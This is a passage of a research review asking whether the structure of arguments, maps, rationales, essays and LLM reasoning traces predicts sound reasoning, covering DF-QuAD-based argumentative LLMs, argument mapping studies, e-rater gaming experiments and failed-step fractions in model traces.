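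One of the two merging methods combined arguments that were close in meaning. This lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average, although removing repetition should help, since DF-QuAD gives repeated arguments extra weight. A possible explanation is that when several models independently produce the same argument, their agreement is itself weak evidence, which is lost when the copies are combined.

### Finding the links that a verdict depends on

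A tree with dozens of arguments is hard to inspect, so it helps to know which ones mattered. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures this by deleting one link at a time and recomputing the verdict. In the earlier DF-QuAD example, a supporter of strength 0.8 and an attacker of strength 0.6 moved a claim from 0.5 to 0.6. The claim would end at 0.2 without the supporter and at 0.9 without the attacker, so the support link contributes +0.4 and the attack link −0.3.

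This test can understate the importance of a reason that the graph repeats. If the supporter appears twice, the claim ends at 0.68. Deleting either copy lowers it only to 0.6, but deleting both lowers it to 0.2. Jin and colleagues ran into this problem in early versions of ARGORA, and they now filter out arguments whose wording is too similar.

In ARGORA, several copies of a model act as experts. Each proposes an answer, and they then support or attack the proposals and one another's arguments, up to three levels deep. ARGORA picks the answer with the highest final strength. With three copies of GPT-4o mini, it beat the best of four simpler methods on four of seven benchmarks, tied on one and lost narrowly on two. The simpler methods included a majority vote over three samples. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 82.6% to 88.2%.

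The researchers also compared the answer that had the highest base score before the discussion with the answer that won after it. When the experts disagreed, the arguments corrected more errors than they introduced on six of the seven benchmarks. This is better evidence for the value of the arguments than overall accuracy, because both answers come from the same run. But the comparison can't separate the effects of the arguments, their scores and their links.

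Deleting links shows which ones the formula's result depended on, but a decisive link can still come from a false statement. ARGORA therefore has a judge model read the discussion without seeing the scores. If the judge prefers another answer with enough confidence, the program looks for a single link whose deletion would make that answer win. These overrides changed accuracy on only three of the seven benchmarks, by half a point or less.

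### Well-formed graphs and sound arguments

A program can process only graphs that are in proper form. DF-QuAD, for example, cannot handle a cycle. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) compared two ways to check for such defects, using an ordinary program and using a language model as a reviewer.

Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed 404 damaged argument graphs three times each. The graphs were copies of ones that human annotators had drawn for 112 short texts. Each copy had a missing required field, two items with the same identifier, a link to something that did not exist, or an added cycle of support. In all three runs, Gemini caught every duplicate identifier and broken link, 97% of the cycles and 93% of the missing fields. The checking program is certain to catch all four kinds of damage.

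The model wrongly objected to 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs, and gave different verdicts in identical runs on about 6% of them. The program raised no false objections and took about a millisecond per graph, compared with almost three seconds for the model. The graphs had only three to ten nodes, and models may do worse on larger ones. Sanayei and colleagues tested a related task, ranking arguments in *Twelve Angry Men*. With the best prompts, the rankings correlated with QuAD's at 0.43 for an act with 11 arguments, but only 0.33 for one with 39.

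The program can enforce only rules somebody has written down. When Bąba and Chudziak had the model add a type to each argument, such as "argument from expert opinion", it used invalid types in 24 of the 112 graphs. Neither checker could have detected these errors, because nobody had listed the valid types.

Passing these checks is almost no evidence of soundness. The argument about time-travelling toasters could pass all of them, and a sound argument can fail because two of its premises share an identifier. The checks are still worth running because they take little effort and prevent meaningless calculations.

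An argument graph can be well formed and still have wrong links, which models can help check. *GRASP* (2026) tested six models on debates in which people had written a counterpoint to each point. It reports that the models gave these pairs an average attack score of 0.756, much higher than for the same points paired with other arguments. But a correct attack link means only that one statement objects to another, and the objection may be false.

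Stable argument strengths don't show that the reasoning is sound either. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a system in which one more round of calculation changed the strengths by less than a millionth, but states that this does not establish "decision validity".

### Inspecting and contesting a verdict

The main attraction of ArgLLMs is transparency rather than accuracy. They calculate the verdict from the tree by arithmetic, so a person can see exactly which arguments and scores produced it. A chain of thought, by contrast, may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

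Freedman and colleagues also prove that a challenge to a tree never moves the claim's strength in the wrong direction. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, as with an objection to an objection, and "con" if the number is odd. Under DF-QuAD, adding a pro argument or raising its base score never lowers the claim's strength, and doing the same with a con argument never raises it. In one example, Mixtral rejected a true claim after giving a fallacious objection a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 corrects the verdict.

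That is an advantage over disputing an answer with a chatbot, where nothing guarantees that a valid correction will have the right effect. But if a user mistakenly lowers the score of a good argument, the verdict moves just as reliably in the wrong direction. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies which changes to the base scores would produce a desired outcome. Knowing these changes could help users see how fragile a verdict is, but it could also help a dishonest user manipulate the verdict.

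The base scores are also hard to inspect. A tree shows that the model gave an argument 0.85, but not why. The problem is worst in the most accurate versions, where a model also scores the claim itself. In MArgE, that one unexplained score raised accuracy by 13 points. Users who want a verdict that rests only on visible arguments have to set the claim's base score to 0.5 and accept more errors.

It is also unclear whether people catch more mistakes with these trees. Freedman et al. planned to test ArgLLMs with people, and both Ng et al. and Jin et al. leave such tests to future work. A good experiment would show people right and wrong verdicts, some with a tree and some with a chain of thought, and count the errors they fix and the correct verdicts they overturn.

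## Argument mapping by people: does it go with better reasoning?

Since the late 1990s, researchers have studied whether argument mapping, or drawing arguments as graphs, makes students better at reasoning. They have barely tested whether a graph helps people catch an AI's mistakes.

### What students draw

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes the argument maps that first-year students learned to draw at Princeton. The conclusion goes at the top. Reasons go beneath it in green brackets marked "because", and objections go in red brackets marked "however". Linked premises share a bracket, and independent reasons get separate ones. A dashed border marks a premise that the argument needs but the text leaves out.

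*Promoting critical thinking through argument mapping* (Crudele and Raffaghelli, 2023) lists the usual steps for mapping an argument. The student finds every claim in the text, rewrites each as a statement that makes sense alone, and decides which are premises, intermediate conclusions and the main conclusion. If the map's purpose calls for it, the student adds unstated premises. The student then puts the statements in boxes and draws arrows from each premise to whatever it supports.

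In *Visualizing Arguments Improves Critical Thinking Skills*, for example, Harrell gave students an argument about where a man called Boris drowned. It has three premises: he drowned in either a lake or the ocean, he has saltwater in his lungs, and if he has saltwater in his lungs, he did not drown in the lake. It concludes that he drowned in the ocean. In a correct map, the two premises about saltwater jointly support "Boris did not drown in the lake". That statement and the first premise then jointly support the conclusion.

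According to van Gelder's *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015), the most common exercise is mapping a short text, which even philosophers can find hard. Students also map their own arguments or turn a finished map into prose.

Feedback takes a lot of work. The Princeton students spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets, revised their maps at help sessions, and then received written comments, often with a model solution. Common mistakes included drawing linked premises as separate reasons, adding premises that the argument didn't need, and leaving out important assumptions. An instructor can't spot these mistakes from the shape of a map. For example, two separate reasons are normal in an argument, and drawing them that way is a mistake only if they are meant to work together in the text.

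### Do mapping courses work?

Studies of teaching usually report an effect size, which is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely students' scores vary). By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An effect size of 0.7 would move an average student ahead of about 76% of the original group.

Van Gelder, who helped devise an intensive mapping method at the University of Melbourne, pooled 26 studies in which students took a test before and after a one-semester course. The average effect size was about 0.7. In the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity, with plenty of homework and skilled instructors, the average was 0.85.

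These studies compare students with their earlier selves, so the gains include whatever the students would have learned anyway. Van Gelder estimates from another review that a semester of college alone produces a gain of 0.11, which leaves about 0.6 for the mapping courses. But much of that could come from being taught critical thinking at all. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* summarizes a meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues (2015), which found an average effect of 0.30 for critical-thinking teaching in general, based on 341 of the better studies. Teaching that combined realistic problems, discussion and mentoring had an effect of 0.57. A good mapping course may well include all three, so 0.57 could be a fairer comparison than 0.30.

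Between 2013 and 2017, Cullen and colleagues compared 105 seminar students with a control group of 56 other Princeton freshmen. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) at the start and end of a semester. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the control students by 0.5, an effect size of 0.71. The seminar students had started about one and a half questions behind, which left them more room to improve. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the seminar's advantage at 1.5 questions.

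The main figures compare as follows:

| Teaching | Compared with | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 mapping courses (van Gelder) | The same students before the course | 0.7 |
| The 15 most intensive of these | The same students before the course | 0.85 |
| A semester of college in general (van Gelder) | The same students before the semester | 0.11 |
| Critical-thinking teaching in general (Abrami and colleagues) | Control groups | 0.30 |
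| Princeton mapping seminar (Cullen and colleagues) | A control group, not randomized | 0.71 |

A grader also scored essays on the same topics, 15 from the seminar and 44 from a lecture course, without knowing the hypothesis or who wrote each essay. The seminar essays scored higher for structure, accuracy and understanding, with an overall effect size of 0.87.

Princeton's enrolment rules prevented Cullen and colleagues from assigning students to the seminar at random, so they looked for control students who had wanted a place but not got one. This makes the groups more alike. However, the seminar was designed to give students at least ten hours of practice a week, with three instructors in the room during class, and the control students had no equally intensive course in analysing arguments without maps. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show how much of the improvement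 came from the maps.

The size of the measured effect also depends on the test. Cullen and colleagues cite recent studies in which students took both LSAT questions and the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, and the effects on the LSAT questions were a third as large as those on the California test. Van Gelder's Melbourne studies, which found an effect of about 0.87, used the California test.

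Other teachers who tried the Melbourne method often got weaker results. In a 2006 blog post, van Gelder replied that they had kept the maps but dropped the most important ingredient, "lots of practice". His objection is reasonable and fits the larger gains in the more intensive courses, but those courses also had better instructors. In making it, he also concedes that maps do little without long practice. He still expects an hour of practice with maps to teach more than an hour with ordinary prose. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign students to two courses with equal hours and feedback, only one of which used maps. In his 2015 review, van Gelder wrote that nobody had run a large trial of this kind.

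Chang, Lin and Hwang (2025) found much the same situation in a later review, *Charting the field*. They searched the literature in early 2024 and found 45 studies of argument mapping in higher education. They classified 34 as quasi-experiments, which lack random assignment, and none as a randomized trial. Twenty-six of the studies had fewer than 50 participants. The reviewers did not rate the quality of individual studies, and they called for large randomized trials. The provisional text of a correction to the review gives the same search results and still describes controlled evidence as limited.

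### A correct map of a bad argument

Even a perfect trial of a mapping course would show only that drawing maps changes how people reason, not whether a graph's shape can reveal sound reasoning. To test that, researchers would have to check whether maps with certain shapes have true conclusions more often.

If Boris's lake is salty, the premise that saltwater in his lungs rules out the lake is false. The correct map stays the same, because a student's job is to show what the text argues. Drawing the map may help the student notice the doubtful premise, but only because the student has to read and think about it.

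A few studies have scored the maps themselves. Harrell's, among the most useful, followed 139 students in one semester and 130 in another, all taking introductory philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University. The students chose their own class, and only some classes taught diagrams. At the start and end of the semester, students read short arguments, identified the conclusion and premises, said how the premises were related, drew the argument in some form, and judged whether it was good.

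Students who drew at least three correct diagrams on the final test made, on average, 56% of their possible improvement in the first semester and 50% in the second. The other groups made between 27% and 39%. Students who drew one or two correct diagrams improved no more than those who drew none. The link between correct diagrams and improvement remained after Harrell adjusted for the lecturer and the students' first scores. On each question, students who drew a correct diagram were also more likely to get all the other parts right.

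This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the other parts ask in words for what the diagram shows. A student who knows which statements are premises and how they fit together will get both right. When students judged whether the argument was good, markers gave credit if the students' reasons concerned the truth of the premises or the support the premises gave, so the scores don't measure whether students could tell good arguments from bad ones. The markers also scored the diagrams by how well they matched the text, so the study didn't test whether deeper or more branched diagrams are better.

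Lynch, Ashley and colleagues studied diagrams that law students drew of arguments before the US Supreme Court (*Computational Argument as a Diagnostic Tool*). A node in these diagrams can be a proposed legal rule, a hypothetical case that challenges the rule, or a set of facts. Earlier work on the same project found that features of the diagrams correlated with scores on standardized reasoning tests and with years in law school.

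Lynch and colleagues then asked two senior law teachers to rank 199 diagrams from three cases. Their rankings correlated at about 0.7, so they mostly agreed on which diagrams were good. But they had the transcripts beside them and judged how well each diagram covered and represented the argument. They also disagreed badly at times. One teacher gave a diagram 1 out of 12, and the other gave it 9.

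In later work, Lynch, Ashley and Chi report that incorrect links in a diagram predicted how well a student understood the argument. The size of a diagram and the length of its text predicted marks on a later assignment. *The Diagnosticity of Argument Diagrams* (Lynch, 2014) used diagrams to predict essay grades. However, a large diagram may just mean that the student is hard-working, and the assignment marks also depended on presentation and background research.

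Only a minority of studies score the maps themselves. Chang and colleagues found nine that measured learning mainly by the maps students produced. The studies by Harrell and by Lynch and colleagues relate maps to comprehension, test scores or grades, but none checks whether maps of a certain shape tend to have true conclusions.

### Do forecasters' reasons predict their accuracy?

Forecasting offers a more direct test, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In forecasting tournaments, people estimate the probability of events, such as North Korea launching a medium-range missile by a certain date, and often write a short rationale. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to score thousands of these rationales.

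They didn't draw graphs, but two of their measures resemble structural features. Dialectical complexity measures how much a writer weighs competing views, which in a graph would appear partly as attacks. Elaborative complexity measures how much a writer adds reasons for one side, which would appear as extra supporters. A third measure, which depends more on content, estimates whether the writer used a comparison class, meaning they looked at how often similar events had happened before. On the missile question, one forecaster noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017.

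The first of their two studies covered 485 paid online forecasters in a 2019 tournament. To allow for the difficulty of the questions, the researchers compared each forecast with a consensus forecast for the same question on the same day. They then correlated each person's average accuracy with the average scores of their rationales:

| Feature of the rationales | Correlation with accuracy |
| --- | --- |
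| Number of words | 0.12 |
| Elaborative complexity | 0.11 |
| Comparison class | 0.18 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 |

All three measures had correlations above 0.7 with length. If we assume a correlation of exactly 0.7 and remove the effect of length, dialectical complexity still has a correlation of about 0.16 with accuracy, but elaborative complexity has only about 0.04. So at a given length, forecasters who weigh both sides more seem to be slightly more accurate, and giving more reasons for one side seems almost unrelated to accuracy. Even before removing the effect of length, the correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters.

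The second study used four years of data from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting experiment that ran from 2010 to 2015. The correlations were higher, at 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity. Some of this may reflect how the project treated its forecasters. It trained some of them to use comparison classes and put some in teams, and both training and teamwork improved accuracy. The data also include "superforecasters", whom the project picked for their past accuracy and placed in teams together. Differences between these groups could raise the correlations even if the features predicted little about accuracy within each group.

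Both studies average over all of a person's forecasts, so they are evidence about which forecasters to trust. They don't show that the same forecaster is more accurate when their rationale is more balanced. That finding would be closer to what we need to choose between several answers from one AI model.

In its fourth year, the project also randomly assigned about 2,000 forecasters to be judged on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, on their accuracy, or on both. Among trained people working alone, those judged only on their rationales wrote 62 words on average, compared with 46 for those not judged on their rationales, and the two groups were equally accurate. In teams, the averages were 73 and 54 words, and the group judged only on rationales was very slightly less accurate. These results cover only people who made at least ten forecasts with rationales of ten words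 or more, so the groups may no longer be fully comparable.

Karvetski and colleagues estimate that, across all four years, judging people on their rationales made those rationales about 21 words longer and improved accuracy by 0.04 standard deviations, less than half as much as training did. But for rationales of the same length, judging people this way raised the comparison-class score as much as training did.

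## Essay scoring: structure that predicted marks and was gamed

Students taking an essay test have a much stronger reason to please the scorer than forecasters in a tournament do, and computers have scored some of these tests for decades. Ellis Page, who developed the first automatic essay marking in the 1960s, accepted that a computer could not tell whether a student had chosen words well. But it could count uncommon words, which students with good diction probably use more often. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares such indirect measures to the books in a house. Someone with three walls of books is probably well read, but interior decorators can buy books by the foot.

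### From counting paragraphs to drawing graphs

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to graduate school. It has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999, according to *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006). E-rater measures features such as grammatical errors, word length and organization, then adds them up using weights chosen to match human marks as closely as possible. Perelman writes that it measures organization and development by the number and average length of an essay's "discourse elements", which he equates with paragraphs. This is a very crude measure of structure, like counting the nodes of a graph without drawing any edges.

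Stab and Gurevych later published 402 student essays in which annotators had labelled the main claims, lesser claims and premises, and had also linked them by support or attack. A program can summarize the shape of each resulting graph as a list of numbers, called a graph embedding, and use that list to predict the essay's mark.

### What the graph adds to the words

*Graph-based Argument Quality Assessment* (Saveleva, Petukhova and colleagues, 2021) tested how well an argument graph's shape alone predicts the argument's quality. It used 304 short texts on debate topics, such as whether TV is better than books. Software split each text into clauses and predicted how they were related. The researchers then corrected the output by hand and added the main claim where the writer had left it out.

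They then trained a neural network to predict how people had rated the texts for cogency. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. One version of the network saw only which clauses were linked. Two others also saw the words, using either GloVe or BERT, an older and a newer way of turning words into numbers. These are the accuracies on 31 test texts, in percent:

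| Rating | Always guess the commoner rating | Graph alone | Graph and words (GloVe) | Graph and words (BERT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall cogency | 54.8 | 72.5 | 68.0 | 63.0 |
| Acceptability | 80.6 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| Relevance | 54.8 | 69.5 | 74.5 | 74.0 |
| Sufficiency | 54.8 | 64.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |

For overall cogency, the graph alone got five or six more texts right than the simple guess, and adding the words made the predictions worse. This is probably because 242 training texts were too few for the network to learn from the words, rather than because the words contain nothing useful about cogency. The test set is also so small that the figure of 72.5% has a margin of error of about 16 points. Saveleva and colleagues call for larger datasets before anyone relies on the result. They didn't test a length baseline or a model given only the words, so we can't tell from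 their figures how much the graph adds to the text.

Acceptability is the rating closest to soundness, because a premise is acceptable if it is reasonable to believe. In predicting this rating, the graph alone beat the simple guess by only about one text in 31.

Marro, Cabrio and Villata (2022), in *Graph Embeddings for Argumentation Quality Assessment*, did compare text with and without a graph, using the 402 student essays. Annotators judged three qualities:

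- Cogency, on a scale from 0 to 25.
- Rhetoric, meaning whether the argument appeals to logic, to emotion or to the writer's credibility.
- Reasonableness, meaning how well the essay deals with counterarguments.

Adding a graph embedding to the text raised macro F1 for cogency from 0.72 to 0.77. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible mark, so rare marks count as much as common ones. With another type of classifier, it rose only from 0.74 to 0.75. The version without the embedding already used some of the graph's structure, since its input paired each claim with the statements linked to it. The embedding did not improve results for rhetoric.

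Part of the gain for cogency comes from the marking scheme, which counts reasons. The top two marks require multiple reasons, so a claim with a single reason gets at most 15, however good that reason is. One claim that got full marks was that cooperation teaches children interpersonal skills. The student's reasons were that children learn to get along with others, that they learn to listen and compromise, and that these skills will help them all their lives. This is plausible, but the student offers no evidence that cooperation has these effects.

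Few essays raised any counterarguments, so Marro and colleagues predicted reasonableness with a hand-written rule instead of a trained model. The rule checks how many counterarguments the student answered and compares the predicted cogency of each side. It was right 80% of the time, but always guessing 0 would have been right 78% of the time. The rule's macro F1 was much better, at 0.54 compared with 0.18 for always guessing 0, because it identified some of the rare essays with a good rebuttal.

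### Well-argued essays for false claims

Rocha, Cozman and Villata (2026), in *Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation*, built a system that scores essays from their argument graphs. They define a text as having minimal dialectical quality if it supports its main points with cogent arguments and effectively rebuts any counterarguments it mentions. The definition deliberately leaves out fact-checking. The system extracts a graph from the essay, estimates the strength of its links, and uses a probabilistic framework derived from Dung's to determine whether the main claims hold up against the counterarguments.

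They tested it on essays by an early version of ChatGPT. Annotators had sorted 172 of these essays into 95 with flawed arguments, 40 that argued well for true claims, and 37 that argued well for false claims. Rocha and colleagues counted both of the last two groups as good. The macro F1 scores, in percent, include three versions of the system and three models that read only the text:

| Method | Macro F1 |
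| --- | --- |
| Graph without link strengths | 67.6 |
| Graph with strengths of attacks and supports | 65.4 |
| Graph with strengths of attacks only | 81.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large, a trained text classifier | 68.6 |
| GPT 4.0 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 |

The graph without link strengths did about as well as the text classifier. Adding the strengths of attacks, which the system estimates from the words, gave the best result, 81.2. However, the researchers had narrowed the choice to the two versions with strengths and picked this one after seeing how both did on these same essays, so 81.2 is probably too high. The other version scored below both RoBERTa-Large and DeepSeek-R1.

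A perfect score on this test would not be evidence that a system can recognize true conclusions. A scorer that always agreed with the annotators would approve 77 essays, 37 of which defend false claims. The proportion would differ for other topics, but the scorer still could not identify which approved essays defend false claims.

A structural standard can also penalize students for honestly mentioning a counterargument. Rocha and colleagues used a formula to combine annotators' scores into reference marks for the student essays. In their worked example, the main claim gets 93 out of 100 for its support, but the student also mentions a counterargument with a strength of 80 and gives a rebuttal with a strength of only 40. The essay's mark is 93 − 80 + 40 = 53. If the student deleted the counterargument, the mark would be 93. Even with a perfect rebuttal, the mark would be slightly lower, at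 91, because the formula would then average 93, 80 and 100.

### Experts try to trick e-rater

Before ETS used e-rater to score GRE essays, it tested the program on two essays from each of about 1,700 prospective graduate students, who had no reason yet to tailor their writing to it. ETS's *GRE compendium*, a collection of research summaries, reports that e-rater's scores correlated at 0.24 with the marks that trained raters gave to samples of the students' coursework. A single human reader's scores correlated at 0.31, so e-rater was only somewhat worse at predicting how well the students wrote in their courses.

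Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, then studied people who were trying to fool the program. They explained to writing experts how e-rater worked, including which cue words it looked for, and asked them for some essays that would score higher than they deserved and some that would score lower. In total, 27 people wrote 63 essays. Two trained readers marked the essays without knowing what each writer had intended. ETS's summaries of the two studies give these rates of agreement to within one point, on a scale from 1 to 6:

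| | Ordinary essays | Essays meant to trick e-rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two human readers | 99% | 92% |
| E-rater and a human reader | 93% | 65% |

The two human readers agreed on the trick essays almost as well as on ordinary ones, with scores that correlated at 0.82, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only about 0.4. E-rater's features tracked quality much less well among writers who aimed at them than among writers who ignored them, as Goodhart's law would predict.

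Raising a score was easier than lowering it. The writers expected 30 essays to score too high, and 26 did. They expected 24 to score too low, but only 10 did. Eight of the 26 inflated scores were at least two points above the human average. The smaller differences may not all be due to the tricks, because e-rater tended to avoid extreme scores and so could score a bad essay too high without them.

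The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Another was to repeat a paragraph after rewording its first sentence, changing a few key words and reordering the rest. DF-QuAD has a similar weakness, since copying a reason strengthens the claim it supports. Other writers fooled e-rater with faulty logic or rambling, as long as they used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

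### Nonsense with top marks

In 2014, Les Perelman, a retired director of writing programs at MIT, and three undergraduates spent four weeks writing BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of gibberish. They submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE, where e-rater gave 16 of them the top score of 6 and none less than 4. *BABEL Generator* also mentions an essay that got 0, with a warning that it was too long.

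One of the top-scoring essays, about theatre, claimed that gravity makes brains send out pendulums, called theatre humanity's most fundamental amygdala, and supported its points with things the writer had supposedly learned in class. Fourteen of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman reached that length by mixing the paragraphs of two essays on the same keywords. Because e-rater also rewards long and rare words, this experiment can't show how much of the score came from structure.

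Perelman also fooled e-rater with sentences that made sense but were absurdly false. One such essay got the highest possible score. According to Time, it blamed high college fees on greedy teaching assistants with private jets and starring roles in films.

Perelman says that in the real GRE a person also scores each essay, and a second person steps in if the first disagrees with e-rater. A student who submitted gibberish would therefore probably be caught. Students also couldn't run BABEL during the exam, but Perelman worries that they will learn its methods by memorizing rare words and padding their paragraphs.

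The evidence that real students do this successfully is mixed. Perelman cites ETS researchers who found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than people did. They suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorize long passages. But when researchers in another ETS study replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, between 80% and 90% of the scores stayed the same.

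### Detecting the tricks

ETS responded by adding filters. Later versions of e-rater flag essays with repeated passages and send them straight to human raters, according to *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014). Other filters check for off-topic essays.

*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes a detector that distinguished essays generated by BABEL from genuine ones with 100% accuracy. Out of 434,656 responses from real tests, it flagged only 76. Human experts had already given each of these the lowest score or judged it impossible to score, so the detector does not harm honest students.

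However, it recognizes only one program's output, and the underlying scoring still had the same weakness. Perelman points out that the newer e-rater in this study, which included a measure of coherence, still gave BABEL's essays mostly 3s and 4s on the two GRE tasks. On a task that required comparing sources, almost all the essays got 5s. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that BABEL is only one way to game a scorer. They also tried a more general measure of whether the words in an essay belong together. It separated nonsense from genuine essays to some extent, but worked better on some tasks than others.

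Language models create a related problem, even when nobody is trying to cheat. *AI-generated Essays* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found limitations in how e-rater scores essays by popular language models, and recommended new features that capture deeper thinking. E-rater learned its weights from essays by people, and a language model may produce the same features without the abilities that usually go with them in a student.

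A language model can also score essays, and it would probably detect BABEL's gibberish easily. Repeating the 2001 experiment would be a much harder test. Researchers would tell experts how the new scorer works, invite them to write essays that get higher marks than they deserve, and compare the scores with human readers' judgements. The essays should include fluent ones with faulty logic, which e-rater scored too highly, and well-argued ones for false claims, which the human readers might overrate too.

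## Abandoned branches as a sign of a wrong answer

A reasoning trace usually includes approaches that the model tried and abandoned. In a graph of the trace, these appear as branches that don't lead to the answer. Feng and colleagues found that the larger the share of a trace in such branches, the less likely its answer is to be right.

### From a trace to a number

They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet each trace and asked it to write a graph in Graphviz, a standard language for describing diagrams. Each node is one reasoning step, coloured light blue if the step succeeded and light pink if it was a failed attempt. An edge runs from one step to another if the second uses something from the first. When a model drops one approach and tries another, the new attempt branches off from the point where the old one started, rather than from the dead end.

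The failed-step fraction is the number of pink nodes divided by the number of all nodes. Suppose that a model has to find two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. Claude might draw these nodes:

1. The problem statement.
2. Try 4 and 6. (pink)
3. They multiply to 24, so that doesn't work. (pink)
4. Call the numbers x and 10 − x, so x(10 − x) = 21.
5. This rearranges to (x − 3)(x − 7) = 0.
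6. The final answer is 3 and 7.

Two of the six nodes are pink, so the failed-step fraction is 2/6, or about 0.33. The fraction depends on how Claude divides the text into steps, but not on how many words each step takes. If Claude treated the guess and its check as one step, the fraction would be 1/5, or 0.2.

"Failed" here means that the model abandoned the attempt, not that it made a mistake. Steps 2 and 3 contain no false statements. If the model had instead written that 4 times 6 is 21 and answered "4 and 6", Claude could have coloured every step blue, giving this wrong answer a perfect score of 0. Feng and colleagues note that this can happen even when Claude can detect that the final answer is wrong.

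### Sixteen tries at each question

Feng and colleagues took 300 mathematics questions from HARP, a collection of US competition problems, choosing 50 from each of its six difficulty levels. They added the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The ten models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek R1 and several sizes of Qwen 3 and GPT oss. Each model produced 16 traces per question, or 4,800 in mathematics and about 3,200 in science.

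The researchers compared the failed-step fraction with two simpler measures: the length of the trace in characters and the share of its text spent on review, which means checking, restating or undoing earlier work. Another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, labelled each passage as progress or review.

Among traces for the same question, a lower failed-step fraction went with correct answers in all ten models and both sets of questions. The other two measures were less consistent. Shorter traces were more often right, but not in every model. Less reviewing went with correct answers in most models, but Claude did better on mathematics when it reviewed more. In mathematics, all three measures were most reliable on the three hardest levels. Detours matter less on easy questions because a model can take one and still get the answer.

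However, the researchers tested each measure separately and don't report how much the failed-step fraction adds once length is known. It can be hard to predict wrong answers better than length does. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-8B solved three kinds of puzzle. Given one wrong trace and one right one, a rule that used only the length of each trace and the kind of puzzle could tell which was wrong about 86% of the time. Part of this accuracy came from using the kind of puzzle, since the model solved more than 70% of two kinds but only 26% of the third.

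### How structural is it?

The formula for the failed-step fraction doesn't use the graph's edges, so a numbered list of steps with the same colours would give the same result. A model assigns the colours based on the text, so the fraction is not a purely structural feature. Drawing the graph may still help Claude decide which steps belong to an abandoned attempt.

Feng and colleagues also calculated 14 other features of the graphs, most of which ignore the colours, such as the number of steps, the average number of edges leaving a node, and the share of nodes that draw on more than one earlier step. All 14 correlated more weakly with correctness than the failed-step fraction did, and most mattered only in mathematics. Depth, measured as the shortest path from the problem to the answer, was one of the more consistent features, and in mathematics nearly all the models were right more often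 when this path was longer. The features that depend on shape alone therefore did worse than the one that depends on Claude's reading, though a classifier that learns from the whole graph might do better than any single feature.

The quality of Claude's labels therefore matters. The researchers checked Maverick's review labels against their own on 30 long traces and found about 90% agreement, but they report no similar check of the failed-step labels. They say that the graphs generally match the traces and that every graph compiled without error, but a graph can compile even if all its colours are wrong.

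### Picking one answer out of 64

Feng and colleagues tested the failed-step fraction by having models answer each question 64 times and keeping the answer whose trace had the lowest fraction. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, this raised accuracy by about 5 to 13 percentage points over picking at random. It also raised every model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. Picking the shortest trace, or the one with the least reviewing, generally improved accuracy less.

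Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the gains amount to one and a half to four problems. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling the 64 answers to each problem, so their estimate doesn't account for how the result might vary with a different set of 30 problems.

Claude probably didn't just solve the problems and colour the graphs to match, since it wasn't given the correct answers and was the weakest at mathematics of the models in this experiment. But a reader can often tell that someone sounds confused without being able to solve the problem, so Claude might have done just as well by reading the traces and choosing one, without a graph. Feng and colleagues don't report trying this.

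The paper also doesn't compare its method with a majority vote, which keeps the most common final answer among the 64. A vote takes almost no computation once the answers exist. The failed-step fraction requires a graph for every trace, or 1,920 graphs per model for AIME alone, so it would have to be more accurate than the vote to be worth using.

On another 180 HARP problems, selecting answers by their failed-step fraction again helped with Claude, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek R1. But when the researchers picked Qwen's shortest answer, or the one with the least reviewing, its accuracy fell to zero. Evidently, a rule that works for a model on one set of questions can fail on another. The researchers suspect that these problems were in Qwen's training data.

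The selection experiment is evidence that failed branches predict wrong answers, although Feng and colleagues present it as evidence that the branches cause the errors. A model that misreads a question will probably try several approaches that don't work and then get the answer wrong. Picking a trace with few failed steps would help to avoid the misreading, even if the failed attempts did no harm.

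### Deleting a failed branch

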